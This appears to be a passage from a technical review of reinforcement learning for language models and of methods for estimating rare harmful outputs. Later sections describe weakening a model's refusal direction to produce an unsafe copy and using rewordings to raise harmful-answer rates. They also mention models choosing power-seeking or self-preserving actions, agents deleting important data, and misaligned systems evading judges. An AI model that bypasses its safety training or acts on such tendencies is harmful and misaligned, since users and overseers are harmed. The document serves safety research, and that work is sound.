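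| Model | Raised chance | Unaltered model | Suppressed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Even a large model needed some initial chance of producing the quotation. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, never produced it unless supervised training had first raised that chance. The unaltered Qwen2-7B made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. At its starting chance, it would write the quotation in about one in four groups of eight answers, compared with one in 26 for the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B.

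Clay and colleagues also tried a single competition mathematics problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. They then had another language model judge the reasoning and give partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, which raised the success rate to 92.2%. For the quotation, they gave partial credit, with more for answers that needed fewer edits to match the target. The unaltered Qwen3-1.7B then produced the exact quotation nearly half the time.

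The researchers conclude that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. The results partly support this. Partial credit clearly helped a model that already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts. But the copy whose chance of success had been suppressed never gave the right final answer, although its partial credit rose steadily. The researchers also designed the credit for one problem whose solution they knew. A starting chance of about 4% led to near-perfect performance on the quotation but only 10% on the mathematics problem, so the starting chance isn't the only thing that matters.

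### How many rewards a model needs

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the amount of training needed depends on the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). In their setting, each prompt has one correct answer of $N$ tokens, with $k$ possible tokens at each position. Training changes only the network's last layer, and some setting of that layer's weights scores the correct token above every other by a margin of at least $\gamma$.

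Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least $\alpha$. Apart from constants and logarithms, a form of policy gradient can then reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ with

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, meaning checks of an answer. The term $1/\alpha$ is the average number of attempts that the base model needs to find the correct answer once.

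The number of queries needed to reduce the average error over all prompts depends on the prompts that the base model is least likely to answer correctly. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.01 on 95% of prompts, but only one in a million on the other 5%. Training can reach an average error of 10% without solving the hard prompts, so it needs on the order of $100/\gamma^2$ queries. To reach 1%, it must solve most of the hard prompts, which takes about $1{,}000{,}000/\gamma^2$ queries.

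If the base model does no better than guessing on those prompts, the number of queries can grow as $k^N$. With ten possible tokens ($k = 10$) and answers of 20 tokens ($N = 20$), this is $10^{20}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no learner that receives rewards only for whole answers can do much better in the worst case. They also prove that using supervised training to lift the base model above guessing on the hard prompts may take about as many labelled examples as reaching the target error by supervised training alone.

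A *process reward*, which checks the answer after every token, removes the exponential growth. The learner can find the correct first token in about $k$ tries, keep it and move on to the second. The worst-case number of tries then grows as $Nk$, which is 200 in this example. Starting runs at each door helped the testers in the five-door passage in the same way.

In a simulation with 32 kinds of prompt, the base model assigned the correct answer a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four kinds. After 4,000 training steps with rewards for whole answers, all four probabilities were still near zero, while process rewards raised their average. The theorem is a worst-case result and assumes a perfect process checker. Real problems usually have many acceptable answers, so the starting chance of success is higher than for one exact string of tokens.

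### Does training only sharpen the model?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. The *sharpening* view is that it only makes the model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. Researchers test this by comparing *pass@1*, the chance that a single answer is correct, with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

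Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0001. Average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but average coverage (pass@256) falls from nearly 1 to about 0.51, because 256 attempts at the second problem will now probably all fail.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models catch up with their trained versions when $k$ is large. Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics model fits this pattern, since it fell behind its original version at 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) flatly concludes that training does not expand what a model can do. In its test of a model with 14 billion parameters, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because a drop from 20 to 19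 problems solved out of 30 would produce the same pass@64 figures.

Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, trained two sizes of the same model family with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on 120 competition problems. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, pass@1 rose from 0.080 to 0.104, but pass@256 fell from 0.512 to 0.483. For the model with 4 billion, pass@1 rose from 0.144 to 0.229 and pass@256 rose slightly, from 0.633 to 0.642.

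The larger model's result doesn't show that size protects coverage. The length limit cut off 21.6% of its answers before training but only 1.2% afterwards, so part of the improvement came from more answers finishing within the limit. Pass@256 also changed by only three or four problems for the smaller model and one for the larger.

Coverage also depends on the prompt. Dilkes and colleagues added one of five general instructions to the prompt, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry. This raised the untrained smaller model's pass@256 to 0.544. The model's pass@256 after training also recovered, from 0.475 to 0.508, when it was trained with the instructions. But the instructions lowered the untrained larger model's pass@256 from 0.633 to 0.558.

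Training with random rewards can make a model better or worse. Clay and colleagues trained models by giving random scores to their answers to 100 mathematics prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already strong in mathematics, improved. OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a set of school mathematics problems, while its general knowledge score dropped by only about three points. Clay and colleagues suggest that the answers a model writes most often also receive the most random rewards, so training reinforces its habits, whether good or bad.

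### When training goes beyond sharpening

Other results show coverage growing. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* reports that standard training on logic puzzles raised a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@64 from 76.4% to 98.0%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, in which problems are arranged by difficulty, can extend what a model can solve in many attempts, but that standard training lacks an effective way to do this because the problems that most need new reasoning give no reward to learn from.

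Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. (This is not the Qu of *POPE*.) Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in turn to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation separately, then were given problems that combined two to four operations. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, with the later figure averaged over three runs.

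| Worked combinations seen | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 |
| 100 | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.046 → 0.311 | 0.548 → 0.979 |
| 300 | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.192 → 0.868 | 0.960 → 0.989 |

All the models could perform each operation almost perfectly by itself, but the two Qwen models still didn't learn the combinations from rewards. Before training, Gemma also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each, but Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Training could reinforce those rare successes, and Gemma then learned to solve problems it had never solved before.

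Training also raised pass@64 where a few worked combinations had made success possible but rare. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 300 combinations, it rose from 0.533 to 0.971. This suggests that training expanded what the model can do, though an advocate of sharpening could reply that pass@64 also jumps when an answer that was already possible becomes more likely. If an answer has a probability of 0.001, 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of producing it. If training raises that probability to 0.05, the chance is about 96%. As with the unreachable states in the taxi task, samples can't prove that an answer is impossible, so the dispute is partly about where unlikely ends and impossible begins, but the practical question is whether the answer appears during training.

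Trainers can make that more likely by rewarding variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, summarise each answer as a vector $h$, the average of the model's internal activations over its tokens. They add a bonus to the answer's reward in proportion to

$$h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{i} h_i h_i^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all the answers in the group, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus is largest for answers whose vectors point in directions that few others share. It can differ between answers even when all of them are wrong, so such a group can still produce an update.

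On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as one trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. The bonus also prevented the loss of coverage at large $k$ that ordinary training caused. Such a bonus is safer here than for an agent beside a lift shaft, because strange wrong answers waste only computing time.

### Losing problems the model once solved

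A model can lose an ability even if its list of training problems never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* calls a loss *endogenous forgetting* when it arises because the model, as it changes, alters its own effective training data. Different problems produce updates, and the model writes different answers to the same problem.

Average scores can hide these losses. For each problem, the researchers compare the model's current success rate with the best rate it has reached so far. They call the average shortfall the *unrecovered loss*, and the average rise from the starting rate to the best rate the *attained gain*. The net improvement is the gain minus the loss. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on mathematics, the attained gain was 28.2 percentage points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so pass@1 rose by only 10.7 points. (Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates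 both figures. As a check, the researchers also chose the best checkpoint with half of the samples and measured its success rate with the other half.)

To isolate the effect of the data's order, the researchers saved successful answers from a reinforcement learning run. They then used ordinary supervised training to train one copy of the starting model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. In all six combinations of model and task, the copy trained in the original order forgot more. For a Llama model learning to program, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The original order also produced higher peaks, but a lower final pass@1 in four of the six cases.

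Shuffling is impossible during a real run, because the later answers don't exist yet. The researchers instead stored successful answers and added a small amount of supervised training on them to each step. They favoured problems the model had recently done badly on, with a waiting period before a problem could be repeated. The supervised training teaches the model to reproduce a correct answer, so it avoids the unstable weights that reusing old data often requires. The table gives results for four of their eight settings, as pass@1 / pass@64 in per cent.

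| Task and model | Before training | Standard training | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5 / 76.4 | 93.4 / 98.0 | 96.6 / 100 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.4 / 22.4 | 31.8 / 31.8 | 58.6 / 59.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.7 / 77.3 | 34.4 / 68.8 | 41.3 / 75.5 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.8 / 80.8 | 60.5 / 69.8 | 59.6 / 77.9 |

Replay improved pass@64 over standard training in all eight settings and reduced the unrecovered loss in seven. The exception was letter arithmetic, where the model has to work out which digit each letter stands for. With standard training, the model stopped learning this task within about 150 steps, so it had little to forget.

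After standard training on letter arithmetic, pass@1 and pass@64 were equal, so the model solved each test puzzle either practically every time or never. The share of training puzzles that produced any update fell to zero. The model had reached something like a fatal state, although the environment was as forgiving as before. It could recover a lost solution only by writing it again, which it no longer did. With replay, it regained some of the puzzles it had forgotten and continued to learn.

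In a test on mathematics, standard training collapsed at the two highest learning rates, where updates were largest, while training with replay remained stable. A penalty for moving away from the base model did not reliably prevent the collapse. Such a penalty protects what the base model could already do, but not what the model has learned since.

The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may forget less because they have more room to keep skills separate. Replay also did not fully preserve coverage, since pass@64 ended slightly below its level before training in all six mathematics and programming settings. Replay also has no successful answer to use for a problem the model has never solved.

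## Rare harmful outputs that training and testing do not reach

Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of producing such an answer, but a billion queries in deployment would produce about 1,000. Passing the test is weak evidence of safety, because 10,000 safe answers rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 300,000 harmful answers in a billion queries.

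Training can also miss the harmful answer. As with rare correct answers, the model gets direct feedback only on what it writes. A training run that samples 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of never producing the harmful one.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A harmful answer can be rare because few users send the query that leads to it, or because the model rarely picks the tokens that make it up. Most safety tests vary the query and sample only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each query. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any *jailbreak* (wording designed to bypass a model's safety training). The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful answer when the model always picked the most probable next token, and when it generated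 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request.

| Model | Single most probable answer | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the answers, and with this many samples even rare mistakes can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Phi-4 and Olmo had lower figures, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than this for at least those two models.

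### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such small probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to show. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. Two queries that have produced only safe answers may have different elicitation probabilities, such as 0.0001 and 0.01, and this difference helps to predict the answers to other queries.

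The aim is to forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ future queries from a much smaller test set. The researchers first measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query and convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate the share $S$ of all queries that would score higher than each. In a test of 1,000 queries, $S$ is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and about 1 in 100 for the tenth. Next they fit a straight line to these ten points:

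$$\ln S = a\psi + b.$$

Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving for the score gives the forecast,

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a},$$

which they convert back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is nearly straight at the top end.

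On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by a third twice more gives 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast probability is about 0.002 for one query in 10,000 and 0.017 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the riskiest query in the test.

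### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, a language model wrote 100,000 different queries. They divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which represented real use. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

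Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

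Real harmful answers can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key piece of harmful information rather than one fixed sentence. The forecast's average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The forecast also correctly went above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where no query in the test set had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but one in the larger set did.

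The method can also forecast *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once. This risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001. Forecasts that extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

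They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.05 on average, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

The researchers had to measure the true values to check their forecasts, so the larger sets contained at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test sets. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate by a factor of a million instead of a thousand.

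### When the test set lacks the dangerous kind of query

A line through ten scores can describe only the kinds of query that produced them, so forecasts based on it can be badly wrong. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

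They trace the errors to three causes. The highest scores in a small test vary by chance, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may also be curved instead of straight, which can push the forecast either way. Finally, the test set may happen to lack a rare, high-risk kind of query that occurs in real use, which always makes the forecast too low.

One of their experiments resembles the lift-shaft problem. An agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these trap-heavy layouts, while a set of 1,920 contains about three on average. The line through the test scores therefore usually reflected the agent's behaviour in layouts with no traps.

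Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, make the forecast from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. The model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they block the part of each update that would raise a task's risk score.

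In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than sixfold. In the grid, the method reduced the error 14-fold, but training the agent to earn more reward did about as well. The method needs the rare tasks in its training data. It can make a known kind of failure easier to forecast from a small test, but the researchers did not show that it helps with kinds of failure absent from training.

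### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because estimating a small elicitation probability by sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They sample from an unsafe copy of the model, then weight the samples to recover the original model's probabilities.

To make the copy, they record the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it while the model writes makes the model more willing to comply. If they remove too much, the copy writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and the weights become erratic. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over after the first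 few tokens. They use a tenth of the queries to choose settings that keep the estimates stable.

The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would usually find no harmful answer. But plain sampling is a poor check on the method's estimates for very rare answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, and a result of zero gives only an upper limit. Some published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, far below anything that 10,000 samples could confirm.

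Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19 for the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such jumps, so the researchers checked them by sampling answers directly. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other wordings of the same question safely.

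They also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, with good results. But each question had 25 versions, and a random split puts versions of nearly every question in both parts, so this mostly tests new wordings of familiar questions.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion events

Training the unsafe copy requires examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to find if the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the copy without any. They choose a measurable signal that tends to accompany the behaviour and adjust the model's weights to strengthen it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the behaviour were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal might be the probability of a delete command. This signal would also be high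 in harmless attempts where the agent lacked the permissions, but these only waste samples. A signal that did not accompany some forms of the behaviour would be worse, because the copy might hardly ever produce those forms and the estimate of the behaviour's probability would usually be too low.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two models, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and one with 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million that depended on whether certain tokens appeared, the method was over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even after counting the compute used to train the copy. On GPT-2, with 128 samples, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. They warn that stable weights on the answers they observed cannot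 prove that the copy covers every way the event can happen.

Other methods don't need an unsafe copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts its effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the event, much as testers can start extra runs at each door of a passage. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics to search by repeatedly changing sampled text, guided by a score. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this search never found events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score these methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when a method returns zero.

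Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous. A steered chatbot in a laboratory only produces text, but an agent with access to real tools could do damage during the test. Forecasting from near-failures avoids this danger, but it relies on the trend staying linear.

### Recovering from an unsafe beginning

Rare states also occur within a single response. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that has begun to plan how to meet a harmful request is in something like a danger state, though it has done no harm yet and could still refuse. But if its safety training contained only examples of safe reasoning, it has had little practice in abandoning a harmful plan. The racing program that learned from near-perfect laps had the same gap in its data.

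*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model this practice. During reinforcement learning, a separate guard model reads the reasoning and labels each token safe or unsafe based on the text so far. If two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the prompt with this unsafe beginning. The store holds 256 beginnings and drops the oldest first. Later training starts from these beginnings and rewards continuations that end in a safe answer. The model gets no reward for refusing a harmless request, which discourages needless refusals.

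The researchers compared this with DAPO, the same kind of reinforcement learning without stored beginnings, and with RECAP, which starts some answers from a fixed set of flawed reasoning. They then made each model continue from its own unsafe reasoning, written in response to jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of safe answers when the model continued from the first 50 tokens of that reasoning, followed by the percentage when it continued from all of it.

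| Model | Original | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.7 / 8.4 | 31.3 / 11.5 | 38.9 / 14.5 | 74.8 / 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9 / 13.0 | 52.8 / 22.0 | 72.4 / 40.7 | 82.1 / 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.5 / 2.8 | 56.6 / 40.6 | 60.4 / 40.6 | 87.7 / 81.1 |

Self-ReSET did best in every case, as scored by a different judge from the one used in training. Models trained with it also answered harmless requests about as often as the original models and kept their mathematical ability. But recovering from long unsafe reasoning remained difficult, and the Qwen-7B model still gave an unsafe answer about 60% of the time after a full stretch of it.

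The models did much worse when the harmful intent was hidden in reasoning that looked harmless. In one such test, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 3% and 10.5% for the best rival method. One likely reason is that the system can store only what the guard flags. 94% of the guard's warnings matched GPT-4o's judgement, but the reported error counts imply that it missed about 35% of the unsafe beginnings.

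The forgetting cycle could affect this store too, because a safer model produces fewer unsafe beginnings. The published runs made only three passes through 3,000 prompts, too few to show whether the model would still be able to recover after much longer training.

### Harm in the middle of a task

A model that is only writing text can change its approach at any point before its final answer, but an agent that has deleted a file may be unable to get it back. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a risk. For example, a user with a nearly full disk might ask the agent to free as much space as possible without saying which files are important.

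All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Harm was common in these tests, but Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to such tasks. Earlier research on safety training mostly concerns refusing harmful requests, and refusal would be the wrong response to most of these tasks.

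Plaut then trained four of the models on pairs of safer and less safe attempts at such tasks. Their safety improved greatly, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness. This is more encouraging than the forgetting seen in many other experiments. However, the safer models were less helpful, even though the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful.

### Behaviour nobody has defined

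The methods of Jones, Angell, Yang and their colleagues all need a rule or a judge that recognises the harmful behaviour. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the estimated probability of that harm is zero, however many answers the researchers sample. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might cause harm that its judge fails to detect. In Plaut's experiments, somebody had to think of the possible risks of each task in advance and list them for the judge.

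The estimates also apply only to situations like those in the test. Suppose real use differs from the test only in that one query in a million is of a new kind that always produces a harmful answer. A sample of 10,000 real queries would almost certainly look the same as the test set, yet a billion uses would include about 1,000 failures that the test could not have predicted. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risks once the number of queries is large enough.

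Testers can also search deliberately for prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones. They also suggest measuring elicitation probabilities while a model is in use and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would add new kinds of query to the data, but only after users had begun to send them, and only for behaviours that someone had already chosen to measure.
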